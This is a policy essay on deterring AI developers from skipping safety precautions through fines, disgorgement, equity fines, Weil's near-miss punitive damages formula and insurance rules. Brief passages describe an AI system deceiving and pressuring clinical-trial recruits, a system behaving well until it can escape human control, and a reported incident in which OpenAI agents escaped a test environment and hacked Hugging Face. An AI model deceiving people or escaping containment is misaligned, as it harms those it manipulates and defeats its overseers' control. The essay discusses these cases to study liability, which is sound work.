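Setting the fine itself, and not just the cap, as a percentage of turnover creates other distortions. Companies with thin profit margins pay more for the same illegal profit. For example, a business that resells AI services might have $20 billion in turnover and gain only $50 million by skipping a check. At 3%, it would owe $600 million, as much as the example developer.

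A company that expects such a fine can also reduce it by charging more and selling less. In Bageri and colleagues' model, a cartel that expects a fine of a fraction *φ* of its revenue, with probability *β*, sets prices as if its costs had risen to

*actual cost ÷ (1 − βφ)*

With the example developer's 25% chance of detection, a fine of 3% of turnover would affect prices as much as a 0.8% rise in costs, and a 10% fine as much as a 2.6% rise. This price effect is a small disadvantage compared with the others.

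### From the maximum to the actual fine

Developers respond to the fine they expect, which may be well below the maximum. If the example developer expected a fine of a tenth of the EU cap, or $60 million, its expected penalty would be $15 million. A fine of 10% of training cost would give a higher expected penalty of $25 million.

The AI Act doesn't set a formula for calculating fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires officials to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made, including under codes of practice. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) adds detailed procedural rules but doesn't explain how to calculate a fine. It generally gives the Commission five years to impose one, with extensions if the Commission takes action in the meantime.

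The Commission's €120 million fine on X, Elon Musk's social network, is a useful guide to how it might proceed. It imposed the fine in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that caps fines at 6% of worldwide turnover. In European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), officials explained their reasoning:

- They found that X had broken the law intentionally or at least negligently.
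- They judged how serious each violation was, considering the rule X had broken, the harm to users and researchers, and the platform's roughly 100 million monthly users in the EU.
- They considered how much the fine had to be to deter a group with Musk's resources, and what X might have gained in subscriptions, advertising and fees.
- They noted that the violations had lasted at least 27 months.
- They found no aggravating circumstances, and treated the newness of the law as a mitigating one.

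The Commission fined X €45 million for misleading "verified" badges, €40 million for obstructing researchers and €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertisements. It did not estimate X's gains or show how it got from its findings to these amounts. EU competition fines follow a more definite method. According to Bageri and colleagues, officials start with a percentage of the company's sales in the affected market, up to 30% for cartels. They then account for how long the violation lasted and add another 15% to 25% of those sales as a deterrent.

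The Commission told reporters that it had based X's fine on the violations, not on total turnover (Eunews, 2025). Euronews (2025) called the amount small compared with earlier fines on American technology companies, such as €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta that April. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended X's fine as proportionate. "We are not here to impose the highest fines," she said (SpaceDaily).

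Officials never raised the fine in this reasoning to make up for violations that go undetected. That hardly mattered for X, because anyone could see its badges. A developer can hide a skipped safety test much more easily, so the same method would produce fines that are too small. The first fines under the AI Act could be lower still if the Commission again treats a new law as a reason for leniency.

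A company can also make its cap harder to establish, as X did by arguing that only its Irish subsidiary's turnover should count. The Commission instead treated every business under Musk's control as one economic unit, and held the subsidiary, two parent companies and Musk himself responsible for the fine. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes this use of competition law as extending liability up the ownership chain.

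When the Commission asked for the turnover of the whole group, X supplied only the figure for one parent company. The fines were below the cap even when it was calculated from that figure. A regulator that wanted to impose a fine close to the cap would need the missing numbers or have to choose a lower amount to be safe. The AI Act allows fines for withholding requested information, but the same 3% cap applies to them.

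American courts can also reduce fines greatly. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) criticises federal sentencing guidelines for rewarding convicted companies that have a compliance plan, a system for monitoring employees. By some estimates, these credits can cut a criminal fine by as much as 95%, although research hasn't shown that the plans work. A cut that large would reduce a $2 billion fine on the example developer to $100 million, so the developer could save more by writing a plan than by taking care.

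### Days and numbers of violations

A daily fine grows with the length of the violation. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Schatz-Warner bill would impose fines of $250,000 a day under standards set by a new AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Daily fines suit continuing failures, such as an unpublished safety plan, because the developer saves money by correcting them quickly.

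A daily fine suits a premature release less well. Lawyers could argue that the violation happened only on the day of release, for a fine of $250,000, or that it continued for as long as the model was available. Even on the second view, a developer that released first and ran the missing test a month later would face a fine of about $7.5 million and an expected penalty of under $2 million, and would keep most of the advantage of an early release.

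Daily penalties are much stronger once the authorities have found a violation. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with a decision. The Commission gave X 90 working days to correct its badges before such payments could start. For the example developer, 5% is $2.7 million a day, or $1 billion a year. This figure doesn't need adjusting for the chance of detection, since the developer has already been caught. Because the charge exceeds the $500 million a year the developer gains from the violation, it would make the developer stop a known violation, but it does nothing to deter a hidden one.

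The number of violations can matter more than the fine for each one. At $1 million per violation, California's fines would reach $2 billion only after 2,000 violations. New York's fines, which rise to $3 million per violation after the first, would pass $2 billion after 668 violations. Under the Schatz-Warner bill, 22 violations that each lasted a year would be enough.

Fines set per violation also depend on what counts as one violation. If a developer publishes a false safety report that stays online for a year, a court could count one false statement, several misleading passages or 365 days of deception. In California, the maximum fine would be $1 million for one violation and $365 million for 365. A developer can reduce the count by putting all its claims in one document, and prosecutors can increase it by dividing the same conduct into smaller parts. A developer that can't predict how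 a court will count has little reason to expect a large fine, and a careless filing error could bring a larger fine than a single reckless release.

The EU's cap might also apply to each violation separately. In the X case, the Commission applied the 6% limit to each of the three violations, so the total could have reached 18% of turnover. If it applied the AI Act's limit the same way, the example developer's maximum fine for four violations would be $2.4 billion. That would be enough to deter the developer if the Commission imposed the full amount.

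### Taking away the gain

Disgorgement means giving up whatever the developer earned or saved by breaking a rule. A fine based on that amount matches the developer's incentive to break the rule more closely than one based on sales or training cost. The fine rises if skipping precautions becomes more profitable, and cheaper training doesn't reduce it.

A penalty that only takes away the gain, known as disgorgement, deters only an offender that is certain to be caught. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) remarks that such an offender should be allowed to plead insanity. With a 25% chance of detection, disgorgement would leave the example developer $375 million ahead on average.

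The harder problem is measuring the gain. Records of staff time and computing costs might show what a developer saved by skipping a test, but the value of an earlier release depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the new model earned $900 million in its first three months and the old one would have earned $400 million, a gain of $500 million. If the developer convinced a court that the old model would have earned $700 million, the measured gain would fall to $200 million. A fine of four times that would be $800 million, but the expected penalty would be only $200 million. That is less than the $500 million gain, so the developer would still profit from skipping the test.

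Some of the gain may never appear as profit. An early release can attract investors or raise a company's share price while the company still loses money. An open-weight developer might earn nothing from the release itself. A court that counted only profits would miss these benefits, so a law that bases fines on the gain would need to include them and add the safety margin discussed earlier.

### Fines paid in shares

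In 1981, Coffee proposed that companies pay very large fines in new shares instead of cash. The proposal started from a problem Coffee called the "deterrence trap". If the authorities seldom catch offenders, the fine needed to deter a company can be more than it owns. A large cash fine can also close factories and cost workers their jobs, which makes judges reluctant to impose it. Issuing shares uses no cash and leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

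The new shares would go to a fund for crime victims, whose trustee would sell them over time. Coffee's 2022 article gives the example of a company worth $20 billion that is fined $4 billion, or 20% of its value. The company has to issue one new share for every four existing ones, so that the fund ends up with one in five. If it instead issued $4 billion of shares at the old price, the new shares would lower the price of every share, and the fund would own a sixth of the company, worth $3.3 billion.

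Market value reflects the profits investors expect, so it is a much better base than turnover for fining young companies. Suppose a start-up has $100 million in turnover, $1 billion in cash and shares worth $20 billion, and gains $500 million by skipping precautions. It couldn't pay the $2 billion fine in cash, but it could issue shares worth 10% of the company. If the example developer's shares were worth, say, $200 billion, the same fine would take 1% of them.

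Coffee expected such fines to influence managers as well as owners. Managers often hold shares or options, and a large block of shares for sale makes a hostile takeover easier. Investors would also have more reason to ask about safety before buying. These effects are weaker where a founder controls most of the votes. Investment funds that own shares in thousands of companies also have little reason to watch any one closely.

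Heavy borrowing and thinly funded subsidiaries would weaken this penalty too, because they lower the value of the shares. Coffee would base the number of shares on their price before the charges became public, perhaps averaged over 30 days, so that news of the case doesn't distort the price. Unlisted companies have no market price, so a court would have to choose between competing valuations.

Another objection is that equity fines would make it harder for risky industries to raise money. Coffee replied in 1981 that few companies had raised capital by selling shares in the previous decade. That reply doesn't apply to AI developers, since Anthropic alone raised more than $80 billion in its November 2026 share sale. But perhaps dangerous developers should pay more for capital, provided investors can tell them from careful ones.

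Equity fines would add little after a catastrophe. The shares of a company that owed $1 trillion would probably be almost worthless, and victims would receive part of a failed business. They work best when authorities find the violation while the company is still valuable. Scotland and Australia have studied the idea and drafted legislation, according to Coffee, but the United States has taken no step towards it.

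### How large can a fine legally be?

The Excessive Fines Clause of the US Constitution's Eighth Amendment limits federal and state fines. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fine violates the clause if it is grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence. Coffee expects the clause to let courts overturn disproportionate equity fines, and it would apply to large cash fines too.

A court's judgment of a $2 billion fine on the example developer would depend on what it compared the fine with. The court could compare it with the actual harm, which would be zero if nobody had been hurt. The fine is twice the $1 billion of extra expected harm in a year, but 0.2% of the $1 trillion that a catastrophe would cost. Legislators could make the fine easier to defend by stating in the law that courts should consider the harm a violation risked and how hard it was to detect. Judges might still hesitate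 to approve a fine of billions of dollars for an omission that hurt nobody.

EU law requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". In a data protection case against a Danish company, ILVA, the EU's Court of Justice held that the turnover of the whole corporate group can determine the maximum fine. According to eucrim's *ECJ*, a summary of the judgment, the court stressed that the actual fine must still meet all three requirements. Under the AI Act, the same court can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines. A group's size therefore allows the Commission to set a large fine, but does not justify one by itself.

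Some laws cap fines at a multiple of the gain or the loss. For American cartels, Bageri and colleagues report a cap of $100 million, twice the gain or twice the victims' loss, whichever is greatest. Coffee suggests double the gain or loss as a possible cap on equity fines. If skipping care had harmed nobody, either rule would limit the example developer's fine to $1 billion, and the expected penalty would be $250 million. A fine capped at twice the gain can deter only violations that authorities detect more than half the time.

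## Can punitive damages for small accidents prevent large ones?

Regulators can't fine a developer for skipping a precaution that nobody has thought of, and courts can't collect $1 trillion from a company with $50 billion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way around both problems in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would make the developer compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

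The main example in Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part, and some become ill. They can sue, and the developer can afford to pay them. But the developer couldn't have been sure beforehand that the system's misbehavior would stay this small. Weil warns that a system with a better grasp of its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. The drug trial is therefore a near miss, a small accident that reveals a much larger danger.

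Punitive damages for small accidents don't require officials to know how to make AI safe. Developers would have to work that out, and might delay a release until better methods existed. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil also prefers this approach to a tax on large models, which would charge careful and careless developers alike. An accident, by contrast, provides evidence about which systems are dangerous.

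### Compensation comes first

Victims can't get punitive damages unless they first win their case. Under a negligence rule, they would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and Weil thinks they would often fail because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe. Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts to treat training and releasing advanced AI the same way, considers this a fairly modest change, and is mildly optimistic that they could be persuaded.

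In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law is broader than Weil believes. Courts can find a company negligent for selling a product that is too dangerous for anyone to use, as Pennsylvania's highest court said of drugs in 2014. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable care.

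If care prevents every near miss, the choice of rule makes little difference for the example developer, because a careful developer would then never face such a lawsuit. The size of the punitive damages matters much more.

### The formula

Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

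- *S* is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
- *EP* measures how closely preventing the plaintiff's injury would also prevent the catastrophe.
- *EA* is the average of that measure over all the compensable harm.

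*EP* is an elasticity, the percentage change in the risk of catastrophe divided by the percentage change in the plaintiff's expected injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.

Suppose a developer creates $1 billion of uncompensable expected harm and $10 million of compensable expected harm. Half of the $10 million comes from AI agents that deceive people, with an elasticity of 1, and half from bad tax advice, with an elasticity of 0.2, so the average elasticity is 0.6. Someone who lost $1 million to a deceptive agent would receive $167 million in punitive damages, and someone who lost the same amount to bad tax advice would receive $33 million. The expected punitive damages total $1 billion.

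Courts would also have to decide which harms are too large to compensate. Weil told Filan that insurance policies now cover at most around $10 billion, compared with the $1 trillion limit assumed in the 2024 paper. Weil would start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that could show it had more insurance.

### How often must near misses happen?

Skipping care adds $1 billion a year to the example developer's expected harm. Suppose skipping care also creates a 5% yearly chance of a near miss that costs victims $100 million, and that taking care would prevent these near misses entirely. The expected compensable harm is $5 million a year, so the formula gives punitive damages of $20 billion. The developer can pay that amount, and a 5% chance of paying it each year has an expected cost of $1 billion, twice what the developer gains by skipping care.

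The table shows what happens when near misses are more or less common. The figures are illustrative and leave out compensation, which is small by comparison.

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive damages under the formula | Amount the developer could pay | Expected yearly cost | Result of skipping care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | Loss of $500 million |
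| 5% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion | Loss of $500 million |
| 2% | $50 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion | Loss of $500 million |
| 1% | $100 billion | $50 billion | $500 million | Neither gain nor loss |
| 0.5% | $200 billion | $50 billion | $250 million | Gain of $250 million |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $50 million | Gain of $450 million |

Below 1%, the threat of punitive damages no longer outweighs the gain. Liability for the catastrophe itself would lower the break-even point to about 0.9%. In the bottom row, near misses are as rare as the additional catastrophes caused by carelessness, and the threat of punitive damages is no stronger than the threat of ordinary liability for a catastrophe.

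These figures include only the risk that care would remove. Weil's *N* covers the whole uncompensable risk, which is $2 billion a year for this developer when it is careless. Using that figure would double the awards but leave the break-even point at 1%, because the developer still has only $50 billion.

The calculation also assumes that victims always sue and win. If they did so only a quarter of the time, the formula's awards would never deter the developer, because their expected cost to it would be at most $250 million a year. If the chance of a near miss were 5%, courts would have to raise the award from $20 billion to more than $40 billion to deter it. If that chance were below 4%, even an award of the developer's entire $50 billion would be too small.

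One of Weil's suggestions would make the awards far too small. The formula defines *CT* as expected harm, but Weil also writes that it can be estimated by adding up the compensable harm the system has actually done. In the 5% case, that would raise *CT* from $5 million to $100 million and cut the punitive damages to $1 billion, for an expected cost of only $50 million a year. Courts need to use the expected figure so that the rare developer that has a near miss also pays for the risk it took in years without one.

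Weil describes the same limit as a ratio. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. Weil concedes that if there are only ten, punitive damages probably won't deter the most extreme risks. The example developer's $1 trillion catastrophe is 20 times its assets, so the developer would bear the full cost of the added risk only if carelessness produced at least 20 near misses for each added catastrophe.

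Punitive damages deter smaller companies only if near misses are much more likely. A rival with $1 billion in assets that gained the same $500 million would take care only if the yearly chance of a near miss were above 50%. For a company with $203 billion, roughly the total of Anthropic's cash and share sale, a chance of about 0.25% would be enough. Punitive damages therefore become less effective as smaller companies catch up.

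### Catastrophes without warning

Nobody knows how many near misses to expect. Weil admits in *The limits of liability* (2024) that punitive damages for small accidents won't work for dangers that are unlikely to produce near misses. An AI system that can hide its aims may cause no small accidents before a large one. Similarly, the first person to make a weapon with a model's help might cause large-scale harm.

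Weil gives two replies. First, punitive damages can deter carelessness even if no near miss happens, as long as developers expect that carelessness would probably cause one. Second, even if one system goes straight from good behaviour to catastrophe, a slightly different one might fail in a small way first, so a developer can't count on having no near misses. These replies are reasonable when a developer is unsure how its system will fail, but they don't help if it has good reason to believe that a particular danger gives no warning.

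Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. The formula is meant to stop this. If a developer halves its compensable harm but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, *CT* falls by half and the punitive damages for each dollar of injury double, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay the same.

This protection ends when the developer can't pay. If the example developer reduced its chance of a near miss from 5% to 2%, the award would rise from $20 billion to $50 billion, so the developer would save nothing in punitive damages. If it reduced the chance to 0.5%, the award would rise to $200 billion, but the developer would still lose only $50 billion. Its expected cost would fall from $1 billion to $250 million, even though the catastrophe was as likely as before. The developer would then prefer suppressing near misses to taking care if suppression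 cost less than $250 million a year.

Punitive damages might also encourage concealment. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages companies from testing for dangers, because the results may help victims prove what caused their injuries and show that the company knew of the risk. Punitive damages increase the amount a company may have to pay because of such evidence. Weil would judge a developer by what it knew or should have known, so developers would gain less by staying ignorant. Ramakrishnan goes further, suggesting extra damages for developers that cause harm and failed to investigate or disclose it, or that never hired independent evaluators.

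Developers can also make accidents harder to trace by releasing a model's weights. If criminals run an open-weight model privately, there may be no record of which model they used. Victims would have a better chance of tracing an attack carried out through the developer's own service, so large punitive damages could push developers towards open-weight release, which is riskier.

A pending award may also lead the developer to take more risks. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing bankruptcy has less to lose and might gamble on a profitable release to save itself. A $50 billion award would put the example developer in that position until the case ended.

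### Estimating a catastrophe that didn't happen

Juries often put a dollar value on pain and suffering, but here they would have to put one on the risk of an event that never happened. Weil proposes that specialists estimate the chance that a model could carry out a particular kind of attack, and the chance that it would do so if it could. If the first is 10% and the second is 1%, the risk is 1 in 1,000, which means $1 billion of expected harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe. Adding up such estimates gives a minimum for *N*, since the specialists will have missed some dangers.

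The jury would base punitive damages on how a reasonable person would have judged the risk when the developer trained or released the model. The accident could help specialists choose which dangers to study, but Weil says it shouldn't change their estimates of how likely those dangers were.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. Accidents closely related to catastrophic risks may also be hard to identify. Trout thinks the signal to developers would be so indirect and noisy that they might invest in lawyers rather than in safety.

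Weil replies that juries can make large errors as long as their awards aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average. This is true only if developers can pay the awards. Suppose the correct award is $50 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $10 billion or $90 billion. The average award is correct, but the example developer can pay at most $50 billion, so it would pay an average of only $30 billion. With a 2% chance of a near miss, its expected cost would fall from $1 billion to $600 million.

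An error shared by most experts would do more damage. If they thought skipping care added a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award in the 5% case would be $2 billion. The developer's expected cost would be $100 million, and it would skip care. Weil argues that setting safety rules requires even more knowledge, since regulators must know both the size of a risk and how to reduce it. But once regulators have chosen a worthwhile test, they can enforce it with a fine based on what developers gain by skipping it, without having to put a price on the catastrophe each time.

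A simpler formula might make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed raising damages according to how many items on a list of AI dangers an accident involved. Weil objects that the items would carry equal weight and that many aren't yes-or-no questions, so juries would still have a lot of discretion.

When someone dies, relatives in almost every state can sue for what they lost, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who died. Taken literally, a quick, painless extinction would therefore create no damages. Weil wants legislatures to change this rule. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, more than the example developer could pay.

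### Would US courts allow it?

State courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil's proposal would require removing that requirement. Courts have kept it despite decades of criticism from economists. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should be based on the chance of escaping liability, and Weil doubts that courts will be any more receptive now. State legislatures could drop the requirement by statute.

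The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned $145 million of punitive damages against an insurer whose customers had received $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, notes that the Court considered even four times the compensation close to the limit, but allowed higher ratios when an especially egregious act causes little damage. The Court added that a defendant's wealth can't justify an otherwise unconstitutional award.

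The example developer's near miss costs victims $100 million and leads to $20 billion in punitive damages, a ratio of 200 to 1. A ratio of nine to one would limit the punitive damages to $900 million. With compensation, the developer would owe at most $1 billion, and a 5% chance of owing that has an expected cost of $50 million. An award within that ratio would deter this developer only if the near miss did more than $1 billion of harm.

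Economic arguments for a larger multiple did not persuade the Supreme Court in *State Farm*. The Cato Institute's *The Conservative Split on Punitive Damages* (2003) reports that Utah's highest court had relied on testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most one in 50,000 cases. Taken literally, that figure would have justified $50 billion in punitive damages. The Supreme Court answered that the argument had little to do with the harm to the plaintiffs.

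An earlier decision, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), is more helpful to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million of punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, and the lead opinion considered how much harm the defendant's scheme might have caused if it had succeeded. $20 billion is small compared with a possible $1 trillion catastrophe. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't be part of the lawsuit. A court could therefore accept that a developer's conduct was extremely dangerous and still reject an award calculated from the possible harm to everyone it endangered.

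Trout thinks this unprecedented use of punitive damages might violate due process. Weil agrees that no precedent exists for basing them on a catastrophe that didn't happen, but argues that a statute could give developers the advance notice that due process requires. Such a law would address the complaint of unfair surprise, but wouldn't settle whether the amount was excessive.

Weil also proposes paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The Excessive Fines Clause doesn't normally apply to private lawsuits, but the Supreme Court has left open whether it applies when the government receives a share. A state-run fund might therefore give developers another ground for appeal.

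### The proposal since 2025

No court appears to have used Weil's formula, and California's and New York's frontier AI laws rely on fines instead. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk on the proposal in February and noted that Weil regularly advises legislators. According to Ramakrishnan, the 2024 paper has been retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil defended state liability law against federal proposals for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

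The strict liability half has attracted more support. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill published in July, would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm. A near miss falls short of that. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) comes closer to Weil's idea by proposing limited strict liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have".

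Ramakrishnan has become less confident in lawsuits of any kind. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote that tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) was the best way to regulate AI because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. The 2026 article says that these abilities are now emerging and calls for regulation before harm occurs.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a near miss?

The clearest candidate for a near miss in 2026 is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm was small enough for OpenAI to pay for, and better containment might also stop a more dangerous system from escaping. Weil's formula would therefore give the accident a high weight for the risk of losing control of an AI, but a much lower weight for the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon.

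A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's computer crime law and on a statute, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, reported in November on a lawsuit over the same incident.

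The nonprofit also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If a plaintiff proved that, a court might find recklessness under existing law. California's computer crime law allows punitive damages for wilful violations, but only with clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice.

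Even a court that adopted Weil's formula might award this plaintiff little, because each plaintiff's punitive damages are proportional to its own loss. Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered, would probably have a larger claim. The total punitive damages would depend on how dangerous the agents seemed before the attack. For illustration, if OpenAI should have foreseen a 10% chance of an accident like this one and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the total would be $10 million. If the foreseeable chance of catastrophe had been 1 in 10,000, the total would be $1 billion.

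## Can insurance, capital rules or shared liability put more money at stake?

The example developer couldn't pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, but it could pay for the risk of one each year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year (5% of its turnover) when it takes care and $2 billion when it doesn't. If its annual premium or tax rose by that $1 billion difference when it skipped care, the increase would outweigh the $500 million it gains by doing so. But someone would have to find out how careful the developer is, and an insurer would also need enough money to pay for the catastrophe.

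### Compulsory insurance

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses laws that let people take part in a dangerous activity only if they have enough insurance. In one example, someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the fair premium, which is what the insurer expects to pay out, is $5,000. A precaution that lowers the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points saves them $100 in expected payments if they are uninsured, but $500 in premiums if they have the cover.

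The law has to require insurance because buying it raises the expected costs of anyone who couldn't pay in full for the harm they might cause. Shavell describes a person with $10,000 and a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm, who expects to lose $1,000. If they buy $1,000 of cover for $100, they would still lose their remaining $9,900 if the harm occurred, so their expected cost rises to $1,090.

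The table gives fair yearly premiums for the example developer, if the insurer can see whether it takes care. The figures are illustrative.

| Cover | Premium when careful | Premium when careless | Extra cost of skipping care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $400 million | $200 million |
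| $500 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

Even with $200 billion of cover, the developer would still gain by skipping care. It would break even at $500 billion of cover, or at about $450 billion if it also stood to lose its own $50 billion. If the insurer noticed skipped care only half the time, the average extra premium would halve, and the break-even cover would rise from $500 billion to $1 trillion.

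An insurer that can't observe care at all has to charge the same premium whether or not the developer is careful. Insurance may then make the developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A $40 billion accident would cost the example developer $40 billion without insurance but nothing with full cover, so a fully insured developer has less reason to prevent it.

Shavell points out that insurance can also weaken a firm's incentive to take care when an accident would bankrupt it even with cover, because paying the premium leaves it with less to lose. If the example developer paid $1 billion for $500 billion of cover, it would have $49 billion left and would spend at most $49 million on care instead of $50 million.

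### Minimum assets

Legislators could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This doesn't make individual firms more careful, but it keeps out those with too little to lose. In one of Shavell's examples, people with either $20 or $50 might cause $100 of harm, and spending $2.49 on care cuts the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. Taking care saves the richer people $2.50 on average, so they do it, but it saves the poorer people only $1, so they don't. Requiring $50 of assets excludes the poorer people, while the richer people still take care. If the richer people had to buy insurance from an insurer that couldn't observe care, the premium would leave them with less than $50 to lose, and they would stop taking care.

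Under strict liability, the example developer would take care only if it were required to hold at least $500 billion. Few companies in the world could meet that requirement. If holding that much in safe investments lowered the developer's return by one percentage point, it would lose $5 billion a year, ten times the cost of the care.

A lower minimum would be easier to meet but would do little. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash. The example supports this view, since having $80 billion at stake would justify spending only $80 million on care.

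The case for keeping poor firms out may be stronger when care limits the damage, as with the shutdown system described earlier. Kim and Koh reworked Shavell's model for this kind of care in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and found that the best policy could be to ban anyone who couldn't pay the full damages. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, that policy would probably ban every AI developer.

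Shavell finds compulsory insurance preferable to a minimum asset rule if insurers can observe how much care firms take. Firms can also often borrow against future profits to pay a premium, so insurance is less likely than an asset rule to exclude a useful business that doesn't have much money yet.

### What insurers will sell

Insurers don't sell anything close to $500 billion of cover. In December 2025, Trout put the largest liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, in the low billions of dollars. A company might get at most $20 billion of cover by combining several policies. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so setting aside $500 billion for one developer would use nearly half of it.

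Insurance cover of $20 billion would raise the most the example developer would spend on care from $50 million to about $70 million. The same cover would make a larger difference to a rival with $1 billion in assets, whose limit would rise from $1 million to about $21 million. Trout similarly expects insurance to add little to the amount at stake for the largest AI companies and much more for smaller ones.

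At the end of 2025, ordinary business policies probably covered most of the small accidents AI had caused. A technology errors policy might pay if a model gave a customer false information, and a general liability policy might pay if a model inside a machine injured someone. Few policies mentioned AI, so an insurer could dispute a claim, although American courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. Insurers had begun to add AI exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI.

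Catastrophes were largely uninsured. Trout thought existing policies almost certainly excluded war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's warning about insurers' capacity, mentioned earlier, suggests that the shortage of coverage continued into 2026.

Insurers know little about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and their prices reflect this. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout each year. After talking to insurers, Trout expected a few specialists to offer a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover at 6% to 10%, and cover much above $500 million to be unavailable. A fair price for the example developer would be 0.1% if it were careful and 0.2% if it were careless. At 6%, it would pay $30 million a year for $500 million of cover, when the fair premium would be only $1 million even if it were careless.

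Insurers also struggle to base premiums on how careful a developer is. Trout discusses an argument by the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that insurers will find it very hard to judge an individual AI company's technological risk. Insurers would probably rely on facts that are easy to check, such as the company's size and the industries it serves, so careful and careless developers of the same size would pay the same. Trout replies that such premiums would still discourage developers from expanding too fast, and that insurers can require precautions they can't price. Cyber insurers, for example, may refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

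### The nuclear model

The United States had a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when utilities were reluctant to build nuclear power stations without affordable cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes the reactor's owner responsible for all the public's claims after an accident. If the radioactive release is severe, the Act also takes away most of the owner's legal defences. In return, it limits how much the industry has to pay.

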